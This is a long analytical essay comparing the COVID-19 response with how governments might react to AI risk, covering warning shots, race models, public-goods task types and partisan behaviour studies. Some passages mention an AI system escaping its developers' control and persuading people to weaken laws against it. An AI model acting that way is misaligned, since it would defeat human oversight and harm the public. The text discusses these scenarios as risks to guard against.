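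The record partly supports Soares. The United States paused federal funding for gain-of-function research in 2014, after an earlier uproar, but let the pause lapse. A 2021 Senate bill to make it permanent stalled. By August 2025, according to If Anyone Builds It, the American government seemed inclined to stop funding such research, but there had been little or no global coordination. The website adds that the problem may be harder to solve now than before the pandemic because it is more politicised. The United States has therefore been able to act alone, sometimes without a disaster to prompt it, but the pandemic has not been enough to make countries act together.

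Readers of Soares's post objected that governments never agreed that the pandemic was a warning about laboratories, since officials who believed that the virus came from animals had no new reason to restrict them. Rob Bensinger replied that governments were also neglecting to invest in vaccine technology, which protects against both natural and engineered viruses. He added that people would have to imagine more after an AI accident, because they would have to infer the danger of a far more capable system from the failure of a weak one. Another reader expected people to blame the AI company's chief executive instead of making that inference.

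Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, pointed out that COVID-19 is a single case and that governments can fail at an easy task yet succeed at a harder one. Another reader gave the example of nuclear weapons, which few states have acquired although many had reason to want them. Governments' failure to restrict virus research is still some evidence of how they would handle AI, and Kokotajlo put the chance of a sane response at only about 10%. Nuclear weapons are also an imperfect precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting them and could pressure their allies. Kaj Sotala recalled that the researcher Anders Sandberg had studied past bans and found that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them", whereas many people do want AI.

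Two other readers, the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, thought a warning shot might lead AI developers to take more care even if governments did nothing. Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland estimated the chances that a warning shot would help. Larsen thought a warning shot unlikely, but guessed that if one came there was an 80% chance that AI researchers and others would devote more resources to safety, and a 70% chance that this would then be enough, which gives a 56% chance of success. Lifland thought a warning shot quite likely, but gave only a 50% chance that safety advocates would have a good plan ready, 35% that they would have the influence to carry it out, and 5% that the plan would then prevent a disaster that would otherwise have happened. Those figures multiply to under 1%. Both called their numbers rough, and they were answering slightly different questions, since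 Larsen did not assume that disaster was otherwise certain. But much of the gap between their estimates comes from the last step, whether people alarmed by a warning shot would know how to make AI safe.

If Anyone Builds It argues that any warning shot would come from a weaker system, because an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could survive. Companies could then explain the warning away. If a terrorist used AI to design a disease, for example, companies might say that the remedy was better AI for defence against pandemics. The website acknowledges, however, that a shock can produce drastic action when someone has prepared for it. American officials who already wanted to topple Iraq's government used the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an excuse to do so, although the attackers were based mainly in Afghanistan. Politicians who already wanted to ban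 superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might use a minor AI accident in the same way.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion from a mathematical model of a race to build general AI. A simplified version shows the reasoning. Let p be the probability that the winner's AI is safe, W the winner's gain, S the loser's gain and D the loss each would suffer in a disaster. Leading is worth pW − (1 − p)D, and following is worth pS − (1 − p)D. Leading is therefore worth p(W − S) more than following, regardless of D. So a warning shot that persuades both developers that a disaster would be worse than they had thought gives neither a reason to let the other lead. If each thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's, a larger D gives both more reason to win.

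The severity of a disaster matters again once developers can make an enforceable agreement to stop, because stopping together would spare them both. In the paper's model too, a warning shot can work if it leads governments to change developers' payoffs, for instance by making them liable for harm.

### The case for a late but strong reaction

*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020), a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, accepts that governments planned badly. (X-risks, or existential risks, are those that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future.) But its author was more struck by what governments and the public did next:

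1. In early March 2020, many forecasters and officials doubted that democracies would impose strict measures or that people would obey them.
2. Within weeks many countries had locked down, and people often stayed at home before anyone ordered them to.
3. Few governments had planned for this, so the reaction must have come mostly from a strong short-term aversion to danger.
4. The same aversion could restrain AI development if the danger became plain in time.

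Behavioural scientists advising the British government had been nearly certain that too few people would obey a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than expected. One LessWrong contributor predicted on 1 March that between 190 million and 760 million people would eventually die, while the WHO's estimate for 2020 and 2021 was 15 million. Behaviour does not explain all of the difference, because early data had exaggerated how many infected people would need hospital treatment.

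Better evidence comes from R, the average number of people each infected person infects. It was between 3 and 4 without precautions, but European lockdowns cut it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In the United States it stayed around 1 for months. The post compares this to a control system such as a thermostat, because people became more careful when cases rose and relaxed when cases fell.

*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* acknowledges that such a reaction has limits. The same late measures would have stopped the epidemic if each case had led to only 1.5 or 2 others at the start, but would have been hopeless if it had led to eight. The post describes a hypothetical AI crisis that builds over a couple of years, with warning signs growing slightly every day. People ignore the early accidents and officials offer reassurance. Then opinion turns suddenly and governments restrict AI, perhaps just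 in time or just too late.

One reader doubted that the reaction would carry over to AI, because people who stayed at home protected themselves. An AI company that stops work alone gives up its profits and gets little safety if its rivals continue. Another reader thought that restrictions imposed at the last moment would hold for several years at most, because researchers would find ways to build more capable systems without more computing power.

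In the United States, Democrats and Republicans agreed on restrictions early in the pandemic, but that agreement was already breaking down by mid-April 2020. If alarm over AI produced agreement that broke down as quickly, governments might have only a few weeks to adopt rules that would have to last for decades.

*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* (2022), a LessWrong post that draws on the whole pandemic, predicts that humanity would neither ban general AI nor suffer the worst catastrophes. People would go on living with AI even after it had killed millions, as they did with a virus they could not eradicate, and would get by with imperfect safety methods. Misinformation would spread once AI affected politics, and party conflict would make any expert consensus hard to trust.

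The pandemic supports the prediction about politics better than the one about survival. A reader replied that expecting a middling result is no comfort if humanity dies in it. Humanity survived COVID-19 partly because the virus killed only a small share of those it infected, and a dangerous AI might not be limited to killing a small share of people.

### Preparing rules before a crisis

If governments do react only after a shock, reformers can at least decide in advance what they want governments to do. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, make this case for Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London. Their reasoning has four steps:

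1. Binding international rules on the most advanced AI are close to impossible under present conditions, because the United States and China put national advantage first and companies have far more money and expertise than regulators.
2. Disasters have broken such deadlocks before. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led to nuclear safety conventions, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and new capital rules for banks.
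3. A disaster is most likely to produce lasting rules where its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers, people trust the relevant experts, and suitable institutions already exist.
4. Governments and companies can put some of these conditions in place before an AI crisis happens.

Writers on AI risk treat COVID-19 as a cautionary tale. The pandemic was large and urgent enough that countries should have cooperated, but they disputed where the virus came from, blamed one another and competed for vaccines. Experts became politically suspect, and the WHO could not enforce anything. Wilkinson and colleagues find that even the Pandemic Agreement recently adopted by the WHO's member states leaves out critical matters or makes them voluntary, including fair access to vaccines.

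Some writers on AI risk recommend drafting treaties in advance, giving government AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, setting up hotlines between governments and preparing procedures to shut down dangerous models. Their best precedent for drafting early is the agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a class of refrigerant gases, which was ready in draft for years before countries agreed on it in 2016. *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, an article published at Georgetown University, also treats pandemic preparedness as a model, because American authorities have worked out ways to identify new biological threats quickly and respond to them.

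Three case studies are not enough to establish which crises lead to good rules, and one of the successes, the response to the WannaCry ransomware, was modest. In 2017 WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reformed how it handled cyberattacks, but Wilkinson and colleagues admit that few international rules followed.

An accident that meets their conditions may also do little to reduce the risk from misaligned AI. A failure of banking software would have a traceable cause and would fall to regulators whom governments already trust, but it might lead only to better rules for banks. An AI system escaping its developers' control would look much more like COVID-19, because experts might dispute what had happened and rival countries would have an obvious company or government to blame.

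Preparation also has to outlast public attention. In *Have we already forgotten the lessons of COVID-19?*, Joi (2026) interviewed an expert on warnings who thinks the world is already forgetting, as urgency fades and people come to see the risks as normal.

### The fear of overreaction

The comparison reached a wider public in February 2026 with the essay *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). Shumer, who runs an AI company, likened the moment to February 2020, when people who stockpiled supplies seemed eccentric, and thinks the world is again in the phase when a danger "seems overblown". He was writing mainly about jobs, and he advised readers to save money and learn to use AI. The essay set off a heated debate among entrepreneurs, investors and researchers, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. February 2020 is a vivid example because the alarm turned out to be justified, but a single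 case cannot show how often such alarms are right.

Chilson and Frazier (2026), in a reply also called *Something big is happening in AI*, object that mentioning a pandemic that killed millions is bound to frighten people. They think Shumer is encouraging panicked behaviour that was not well suited even to COVID-19, and fear that frightened legislators will restrict a technology that could benefit almost everyone. Both work with the Abundance Institute and favour laws that limit government interference with the use of AI.

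Their objection shows how much the lesson for AI depends on the dispute over closures. Krakovna thinks governments did too little at first, whereas Macedo and Lee think governments later did too much. Both could be right, because a government that neglects easy preparation may later have only disruptive emergency measures left. That would be a reason to test AI systems and plan for accidents early, even for someone who opposes drastic restrictions.

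### Where the comparison breaks down

A virus and an AI differ in ways that affect all these arguments, and some of the differences make AI the easier problem.

Far fewer people would have to cooperate to contain an AI threat than to contain the pandemic. Almost anyone could carry the virus, so slowing it depended on the daily choices of hundreds of millions of people. Shumer estimates that a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies are shaping the future of AI. One reader of Soares's post noted that a few countries also control crucial stages in making advanced chips, so their governments could limit what everyone else builds, at least for a time. A voter who dislikes AI regulation cannot build a frontier model at home, so the general public's partisan gap might matter less for AI than it did for masks, although parties would still fight over the laws. This advantage would shrink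 if developers learned to build dangerous systems with much less computing power.

Governments could also prevent the danger from arising, since an AI exists only if someone builds it, whereas new viruses emerge in nature. This is a difference of degree, because better laboratory safety and less contact with wild animals could prevent some pandemics too.

Some of Krakovna's readers thought AI would bring fewer surprises than COVID-19, which forced governments to manage problems few living officials had faced, such as closing most of an economy. They thought the causes of misalignment should already be familiar from weaker AI systems. But many of the failures of 2020, such as the shortage of masks, involved problems that experts had foreseen. Familiarity also helps only if developers understand what went wrong. If Anyone Builds It contrasts aviation, where investigators trace each crash to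 its causes, with AI companies, which retrain a misbehaving model until the fault becomes rare without finding out why it occurred.

Other differences make AI harder to coordinate against. Governments could count COVID-19 deaths every day, while the harm people fear most from AI has not happened and may give little notice. *If Anyone Builds It* says that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Visible deaths are probably much of the reason the reaction in March 2020 was so fast. They did not produce lasting agreement, though, since Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about the danger as deaths mounted. A threat with no deaths to count could divide people at least as easily.

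AI is also profitable. Nobody wanted the virus, yet many people resisted measures against it because of the burdens those measures imposed on them. With AI, the threat comes from the product itself. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that the largest cloud-computing companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, whereas Britain set up its AI safety institute with £100 million over two years. AI's profitability counts heavily against the hopeful reading, because the people best placed to stop developing it would also lose the most by doing so.

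Finally, an AI might argue against efforts to control it. A reader of *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* expected highly persuasive AI systems to weaken any law passed against them, and others have suggested that a dangerous AI could find human allies in a divided country. The pandemic offers no direct evidence on this, because a virus cannot persuade anyone. But Americans divided over COVID-19 anyway, and AI companies already have human lobbyists. The digital industry's reported spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025.

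## Which tasks needed everyone to cooperate and which needed only a few

A divided public hampers some of the tasks in fighting an epidemic far more than others. Slowing the virus in a large city takes the cooperation of millions of people, but a single laboratory can invent a vaccine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the usual way of classifying such tasks in 1983, and another economist, Scott Barrett, later applied it to cross-border problems, including infectious disease.

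Both wrote about public goods, such as clean air, which benefit people whether or not they helped provide them, and which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Everyone is tempted to free-ride, which means enjoying the benefit and leaving the work to others. The harm from free-riding depends on how separate efforts combine. Suppose people or countries make efforts q₁, q₂, …, qₙ, and Q is the protection they all receive.

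- In a sum task, Q is the total, q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ. Distancing in a city is roughly like this, because each person who stays at home removes some chances for the virus to spread.
- In a weakest-link task, Q is the smallest of the efforts. Containing a new outbreak comes close, because one region that lets the virus spread can reinfect all the others.
- In a best-effort task, Q is the largest of the efforts. Once one team has invented a vaccine that works, it matters little that other teams failed.

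If two groups each make an effort of 8 and a political quarrel leads one to cut its effort to 2, the sum falls from 16 to 10, a loss of just over a third. The weakest-link result falls from 8 to 2, a loss of three-quarters. The best-effort result stays at 8.

### When one country will do the work alone

According to Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the country that gains most from something like a vaccine will probably pay for it, even if nobody else does, when its own benefit exceeds the cost. The polio vaccine met this condition because it was worth its cost to the United States alone. The American government likewise had ample reason of its own to pay for COVID-19 vaccines, and it did so through Operation Warp Speed during a bitter election year.

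Best-effort tasks can still go undone when the countries able to do them gain too little. In 2000, only 10% of the world's health research money went to the 90% of the disease burden that fell on the poorest people. A country that paid for this research alone would gain less than it spent, although the benefits to all countries together may be far greater than the cost, so several countries have to share it.

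Inventing a vaccine is also a separate task from getting people to take it. Doctors had a smallpox vaccine long before the world got rid of smallpox, because eradication required every country to stop the disease. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods noted that eradication may have depended on a lull in Sudan's civil war, which the WHO could not bring about. In the SARS outbreak of 2003, China's secrecy denied other countries the chance to prepare, and the disease spread around the world within weeks. International rules at the time required governments to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

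Economists disagree about whether some COVID-19 tasks needed everyone to cooperate. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, treat distancing, mask-wearing and vaccination as weakest-link tasks, because a country that relaxes its controls can export infections to the rest. This fits a country trying to keep the virus out altogether better than it fits a city with thousands of cases. If 80% of residents keep their distance, the city will have fewer infections than if 40% do, even though the least careful resident doesn't keep their distance in either case.

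### Why people who want the same thing can still fail

Nobody gains by doing less than everyone else in a weakest-link task, because he also cuts his own protection. Such tasks might therefore seem easy. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that people did free-ride least in weakest-link tasks and most in best-effort ones.

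People can fail at a weakest-link task even when no one wants to free-ride, because they doubt one another. In an experiment that Caparrós and Finus ran with two colleagues, each member of a group of eight chose a number from 1 to 7, where a higher number meant more effort. A player earned 60 points, plus 20 times the lowest number anyone chose, minus 10 times their own number. Choosing 1 guaranteed 70 points, while choosing 7 earned 130 if everyone else also chose 7 but only 10 if anyone chose 1.

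Suppose a player thinks each of the seven others has a 90% chance of choosing 7 and a 10% chance of choosing 1. The probability that all seven choose 7 is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Choosing 7 then earns her about 67 points on average, less than the 70 she would get for certain by choosing 1. Every number from 2 to 7 earns less on average than 1, so a small doubt about each player is enough to make 1 the best choice. In the experiment, the average choice fell below 2 as the group played more rounds.

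The players in Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiment moved in turn, so the later ones could see what others had done before deciding. In an epidemic, people often have to decide without that information. Affective polarization may therefore do damage even when the parties agree about policy. A person who thinks the other party's supporters are selfish may expect them to be careless, and see no point in making sacrifices that would be wasted.

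Agreements helped in another version of the laboratory game, where players could form a team if everyone who volunteered then confirmed. The lowest number that any member proposed became the number for the whole team, so nobody made more effort than her teammates. Groups then typically achieved a minimum between 4 and 7. Caparrós and Finus add that trust is not enough where countries differ in what they can afford, because the poorest would choose a low level of effort even if they trusted everyone else. Richer countries may then have to pay poorer ones to do more. Caparrós and Finus think such payments are in the richer countries' own interest, because outbreaks abroad will eventually reach them. With these payments, a treaty between very unequal countries can be easier to sustain than one among similar countries.

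### A worked example with two groups

Vaccination can be a sum task or something close to a weakest-link task, depending on how much people mix. Imagine a disease in which each case would infect three others if nobody were immune. The population consists of two groups of equal size, one 90% immune and the other 50% immune, and immunity is perfect. (The real partisan gap in vaccination was narrower, at 26 points in January 2022.)

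On average 70% of the population is immune, whether or not the groups mix. If people mix at random, each infected person exposes three others, but only 30% of those are susceptible. Each case therefore infects 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 others, and the outbreak dies out. If the groups never meet, each case in the less immune group infects 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 others, and the disease spreads there, while each case in the more immune group infects only 0.3.

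Most real societies lie between these extremes. Let w be the share of each person's contacts within their own group, so w is 0.5 under random mixing and 1 under complete separation. The following two-by-two matrix gives the average number of new infections that one case causes in each group.

| | Caused by a case in the 90% immune group | Caused by a case in the 50% immune group |
|---|---|---|
| New infections in the 90% immune group | 0.3w | 0.3(1 − w) |
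| New infections in the 50% immune group | 1.5(1 − w) | 1.5w |

For instance, an infected person in the less immune group has 3w potentially infectious contacts within that group, and half of those contacts are susceptible, so that person infects 1.5w of them on average.

After a few rounds of infection, each group's share of cases stabilizes, and total cases then multiply by a constant factor R each round until immunity from infection builds up. R is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the larger solution of R² − 1.8wR + 0.45(2w − 1) = 0. The outbreak grows if R is above 1, which happens when w exceeds 11/18, meaning that more than about 61% of contacts fall within people's own group. That takes only modest sorting, since random mixing already produces 50%. At 80%, R is about 1.22.

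Separation also changes whose vaccination matters. Suppose a campaign can immunise another tenth of either group. Under random mixing, R falls from 0.9 to 0.75 whichever group it chooses. When 80% of contacts are within groups, extra effort by the willing, well-protected group can no longer make up for the other's reluctance. Immunising the last tenth of the well-protected group lowers R only from 1.22 to 1.20, and the disease keeps spreading. The same number of doses in the other group would lower R to 0.98 and end the outbreak.

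Real COVID-19 vaccines only partly blocked transmission. Brookings (2021) reported that the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines were at first about 95% effective against infection and severe disease in trials, but that their effectiveness varied as new variants appeared. A vaccinated group would therefore be less protected than the example implies, and infections could spread more easily between the groups.

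### When each side rejects what the other adopts

The worked example takes the gap in immunity as given. *Coupled dynamics of behaviour and disease contagion among antagonistic groups* (Smaldino and Jones, 2021) models how a gap in precautions could arise and what it would do to an epidemic. It builds on Salathé and Bonhoeffer's finding that a population needs a substantially higher vaccination rate to reach herd immunity when people who refuse vaccines cluster together.

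In Smaldino and Jones's model, people are either careful (they wear masks or keep their distance) or careless. A careless person may become careful spontaneously or by copying careful members of his own group. A careful person may stop when he sees the other group taking the same precautions. In the main simulations, one group spontaneously takes up precautions at 100 times the rate of the other. An infected person infects about 4.3 others if everyone is careless and just under one if everyone is careful, so precautions could stop the epidemic if everyone took them at the same time.

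If neither group is averse to the other, both end up careful, though one takes longer. Aversion makes both groups less careful, even the one that started first. Once aversion is stronger than the influence of a group's own side, the later group may adopt precautions briefly and then abandon them almost completely. This can happen even if both groups are equally inclined to be careful at first, so a small head start can decide which side becomes identified with the precaution.

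The effect on infections depends on who meets whom. Without aversion, a slower group that keeps to itself can largely escape infection, because the other group has become careful by the time the virus would have spread between them. With aversion, the delay means the virus arrives after people have begun to drop their precautions, and infections peak higher in both groups. A careful group that mostly keeps to itself may also suffer a second wave, because it suppresses the virus early and then relaxes while the disease spreads through the careless group and eventually returns.

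Smaldino and Jones warn against using such a simple model for specific predictions. The simulated people do not become more careful when infections rise, although many real people did in 2020. The model also assumes that aversion exists rather than testing for it. American mask-wearing does not fit the strongest version of aversion well, since Republicans in Democratic-leaning states wore masks more often than Republicans elsewhere, even though they saw more Democrats wearing them. Mask mandates may explain some of that. The model's more useful result is that aversion can raise infections on both sides without making either side give up precautions entirely.

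### Which kind of task is AI safety?

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the same classification to AI. It treats developing shared safety standards as a sum task, monitoring as a weakest-link task and technical breakthroughs as a best-effort task. On closer inspection, each may fit a different category.

Restraining developers resembles a weakest-link task, because when someone first builds a dangerous system depends on the least restrained developer able to build it. Laws have the same weakness if companies can move to wherever the rules are laxest, a risk that Blomquist and colleagues call regulatory flight. But a country that neglects an outbreak gains little from other countries' care, whereas a developer that carries on while its rivals stop may win the market or a military advantage. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* puts mutual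 restraint in a separate category from weakest-link tasks. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* likewise distinguishes problems in which everyone's interests converge from races in which they diverge. If developers believe they are in a race, reassuring them that others will stop could tempt them to go faster.

The small number of participants makes restraint more feasible. Chatham House notes that the United States and China together outspend the rest of the world on AI. Barrett argues that two countries can enforce an agreement by each threatening to break it if the other does, provided each would prefer that both comply than that neither does. The threat is weaker when an agreement has many members, because carrying it out would hurt all those still complying. For example, other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change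 even after the United States refused to join. An agreement on AI would also require each side to see what the other was building.

Detecting AI misbehaviour combines several kinds of task. Blomquist and colleagues want basic monitoring wherever anyone develops or uses AI, modelled on disease surveillance, since a dangerous system could go unnoticed in the one place nobody watches. Inventing a better test for deception, however, is a best-effort task, and a single research group that finds a flaw in a widely used model could warn everyone. Collecting accident reports is closer to a sum task, because each report adds to what investigators know. A country could therefore be very good at discovering how AI systems misbehave and still miss a dangerous system that nobody was monitoring.

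Inventing AI safeguards looks most like inventing a vaccine, because one laboratory could discover how to make AI systems reliably safe and give the method to everyone else. But according to Blomquist and colleagues, safety research often makes AI more capable too, a problem that vaccine makers did not face to the same degree. A company or government might therefore keep a discovery secret to preserve its lead, and the discovery would then protect only those who made it.

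*Best practices already exist*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, disputes whether invention is the main problem, arguing that developers already know of many cheap measures against the risks of current and near-future systems but are not using them. If so, much of the work is more like vaccination than vaccine research, because a careful company cannot do it for a careless one. The post accepts that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, so the world may still need a new discovery for far more capable systems, however diligently developers apply existing methods.

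## Whether party changed what people did about distancing and masks

In 2020 polls, Republicans reported keeping less distance and wearing masks less often than Democrats did. But people can misreport what they do, and Democrats more often lived where the virus hit first and restrictions came earliest. To find the effect of party itself, researchers had to compare people who faced similar risks, costs and rules.

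### What phones recorded

*Polarization and public health* (Allcott, Boxell and colleagues, 2020) begins with a simple model of why careful people might behave differently. A person keeps going out until the benefit of one more outing no longer outweighs the expected harm from infection. Two people may stop at different points without either making a mistake, because one would lose more income by staying home, lives where the virus is more common, or is older and would suffer more from it. If two people are alike in all three respects and still behave differently, they probably disagree about how dangerous the virus is.

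The team used location records from about 45 million phones to count weekly visits to shops, restaurants, hospitals and other places from late January to mid-July 2020. They then compared counties by Trump's share of the 2016 vote. The gap in visits between counties with higher and lower Trump shares barely changed when they compared counties only within the same state and week, which removed the effect of statewide orders. Adjusting for population density, local cases and deaths, economic conditions and weather reduced the gap more but did not remove it.

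In the week of 6 April, when Americans moved around least, a very Republican county had 11.5% more visits than an otherwise similar, very Democratic one, where Trump's vote share was about 39 points lower. By the week of 11 May the difference was 15.2%. With the same adjustments, no such gap appeared in 2019, so the difference was not just because people in Republican counties usually go out more in spring.

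Very Republican counties cut back less than very Democratic ones, but the difference was small next to the overall fall in visits. If visits in a county drop from 100 a week to 36, an extra 11.5% is about 4 visits, or 6.5% of the drop of 64. Allcott and colleagues report that same share for the week of 6 April. By mid-May the share was 15%, because visits had partly recovered while the gap had grown.

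The result held in every variation the team tried except one that included only the more Republican half of counties. The timing also fits a response to the pandemic. In *The spread of COVID-19 increases with individual mobility*, Parker, Mejia and Pestilli (2021) found no link between a county's vote for Trump and its residents' movements before 14 March 2020, and a strong link from then until late June. They do not claim that politics caused the change.

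Gollwitzer and colleagues (2020) tracked about 15 million phones and found that between March and May, Trump-voting counties reduced their movement 14% less than Clinton-voting counties. The gap widened over those months, even as the virus reached rural areas. Infections and deaths later grew faster in the counties that had distanced less. A Johns Hopkins review of the study, *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes*, advises caution because party, distancing and other important factors were all hard to measure. The link to infections is the weaker part of the study, since Trump-voting counties differed from the rest in many ways that could affect an epidemic.

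### From counties to individuals

A county's vote does not show which residents were going out. Assuming that a pattern across places also holds for the individuals in them is called the ecological fallacy. In principle, the extra visits in Republican counties could have come from Democrats who lived there and saw little danger nearby.

Differences in circumstances or location are unlikely to explain the whole party gap in distancing. Allcott and colleagues surveyed 2,000 adults in early April 2020. After adjustment for their circumstances, strong Democrats reported cutting contact with other people by 72.1% and strong Republicans by 67.8%. The gap in beliefs was wider, with strong Democrats putting the chance of catching the virus within a month without distancing at 60.5% and strong Republicans at 49.6%. Comparing people within the same county gave similar results.

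People sometimes tell pollsters what flatters their party even when they don't believe it. To test for this, the team offered about half the respondents money for accurately predicting the number of new cases in April. Payment shrank the partisan gap on an openly political question but not the gap in predictions, so Republicans and Democrats apparently did disagree about the danger.

Allcott and colleagues also estimated what the disagreement cost, holding the total amount of distancing fixed. Each further cut in contact is harder to bear than the last, so two similar people can reach the same total at lower cost by splitting it equally. The typical respondent wanted $1,500 to give up all contact outside the household for a month. If each further cut gets harder at a steady rate, cutting a share x of one's contacts costs $1,500x². Each party's strong supporters were 2.15 percentage points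 from the midpoint between them, which adds 1,500 × 0.0215², or about 69 cents per person per month and $2.7 billion a year nationally. The estimate excludes any extra illness caused by Republicans' doubts reducing the total amount of distancing.

The most detailed record of individual behavior comes from the Berkeley Interpersonal Contacts Study, which surveyed Americans repeatedly during the first 13 months of the pandemic. *Partisan differences in health behaviors can impact respiratory disease dynamics* (Soria, Dorélien and colleagues, 2026) uses its data and reports that Republicans had an average of 6.6 contacts a day and Democrats 5.3. Among people who had any contacts, 54.8% of Republicans and 65.6% of Democrats wore masks. After adjustment for age, race, sex, education, work, household size, state, local death rates and mask mandates, the gaps were 1.1 contacts a day and 7.5 percentage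 points in mask use, so these factors accounted for roughly a fifth of the gap in contacts and just under a third of the gap in masks.

Fan, Orhun and Turjeman (2023), in *A tale of two pandemics*, combined phone records with 13,334 survey responses gathered between April 2020 and February 2021. The partisan gap lasted throughout that period, even among people at heightened risk of dying from COVID-19.

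### Governors' messages

A lasting gap between the parties does not show that leaders created it. A more direct test is to see what people did just after a leader spoke. Grossman, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Political partisanship influences behavioral responses to governors' recommendations for COVID-19 prevention*, used Twitter to date each governor's first advice to stay at home. They compared the change in time at home in that governor's counties with the change over the same days in counties whose governors had not yet given such advice. This comparison, called difference-in-differences, is valid only if time at home had been following the same trend in both sets of counties beforehand, as it appears to have been.

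A governor's first message increased the time a typical phone spent at home by 10.4 minutes a day, on top of any effect of official orders. The increase was 21.2 minutes in counties that had voted for Clinton and 10.0 in counties that had voted for Trump. Stay-at-home orders had a similar effect, adding 8.4 minutes.

The partisan difference appeared only in states with Republican governors, where the message added 28.6 minutes in the median Democratic county and 3.7 minutes in the median Republican one. Grossman and colleagues detected no difference between the two kinds of county in states with Democratic governors.

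This result fits poorly with a simple theory of party cues, which predicts that Republicans would listen most to Republican governors. Grossman and colleagues suggest that a warning is more convincing when it goes against the position of the speaker's party, so Democrats took Republican governors' advice as a sign that the danger was serious. That explains the Democrats' strong response better than the Republicans' weak one. Republicans in those states may have weighed their governor's advice against Trump's reassurances. But Republicans under Democratic governors faced the same conflict, and Republican counties there followed the governor's advice about as much as Democratic counties did.

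When the response is measured as a percentage change instead of in minutes, the basic difference between Trump-voting and Clinton-voting counties is small and could be due to chance, although the contrast under Republican governors remains. Residents may also have been reacting to local news that became alarming just as governors spoke. The study adjusted for cases and deaths but could not adjust for everything residents had heard.

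### What Fox News added

Television is harder to study because viewers choose what they watch. People who already doubt that the virus is dangerous may prefer a presenter who agrees with them. *Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022) reduced this problem by comparing two presenters with similar audiences on Fox News, a conservative network. Tucker Carlson warned viewers about the virus from January 2020 and blamed China for concealing it. Sean Hannity, whose programme followed Carlson's, mostly ignored or played down the threat until early March.

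In a survey of 1,045 Fox viewers aged 55 or over, those who watched Hannity began taking precautions about four days later than other Fox viewers, and those who watched Carlson about three days earlier. Across counties, a one-standard-deviation increase in Hannity's audience relative to Carlson's was associated with 2% more deaths by 21 March and 9% more by 11 April.

Hannity's viewers might still have differed from Carlson's in some way that affected their health. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore looked for differences in exposure that were unrelated to viewers' opinions of the two men. In some areas, more people who do not watch Fox have the television on during Hannity's hour. Where Fox is popular in general, that habit should expose more people to Hannity, so the researchers combined the habit with Fox's popularity to predict the size of his audience relative to Carlson's. Counties with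 a larger predicted audience for Hannity also had more cases and deaths. The effect on cases began to fade in mid-March, after Hannity's coverage had moved closer to Carlson's, which a permanent difference between the counties would be hard put to explain.

A second approach uses channel numbers. Viewers watch a channel more when its number is low, and cable companies assigned the numbers fairly haphazardly long before the pandemic. ProMarket's *The Persuasive Effect of Fox News* (2020) explains how the researchers used these numbers to compare more than 2,000 local cable systems. The published version, Simonov, Sacher and colleagues (2022), *Frontiers: The Persuasive Effect of Fox News*, used location data from about 8 million phones. A 10% increase in Fox viewing in a postal district lowered the share of people staying at home by 0.76 percentage points. Results for CNN and MSNBC, which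 supported lockdowns, were inconclusive.

Where Fox has a low channel number, it usually keeps it for years, so Simonov and colleagues may have measured the effect of watching Fox for a decade as well as the effect of its pandemic coverage. Comparing Hannity with Carlson isolates the effect of the coverage better. The evidence on deaths is less settled. Bursztyn and colleagues cite one study in which Fox viewing as a whole clearly raised death rates and another in which the increase could have been due to chance.

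The studies of Fox support part of the partisan explanation, because people behaved differently after hearing different accounts of the danger. They also show that Republicans did not inevitably resist precautions, since Carlson's largely conservative audience acted sooner than other Fox viewers. Rabb and colleagues found that even Hannity made several favourable statements about masks in the spring of 2020.

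### Most people stayed away without being ordered to

Orders to close businesses, which caused much of the political fight, explain little of the fall in shopping. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) compared businesses within the same commuting area in counties with and without restrictions. Customer traffic fell by 60 percentage points overall, and legal restrictions accounted for only 7 of them. According to NBER's *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business*, the result was similar whether neighbouring counties shut at different times or one of them never shut.

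Customer traffic began to drop before the orders, and it fell further where more people had died. Customers also moved from large, busy shops to quieter ones of the same kind, as people avoiding infection would. When states lifted their orders, business recovered only slightly. The orders did change where people spent money, moving customers from restaurants and bars to grocers and from "non-essential" businesses to "essential" ones.

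Millions of people, in Republican as well as Democratic counties, changed their behaviour at nearly the same time without a law requiring it. This is encouraging for coordination, but they were protecting themselves from a danger they could see nearby. Deaths also lag infections by weeks, so a population that waits for local deaths before reacting will react late.

Governments also influenced voluntary behaviour. Grossman and colleagues found that governors' advice, which carried no penalty, changed people's behaviour about as much as their orders did. Comparing neighbouring counties would also miss part of an order's effect if news of a closure in one county frightened people in the next. Some measures, such as school closures, could not have come from individual caution.

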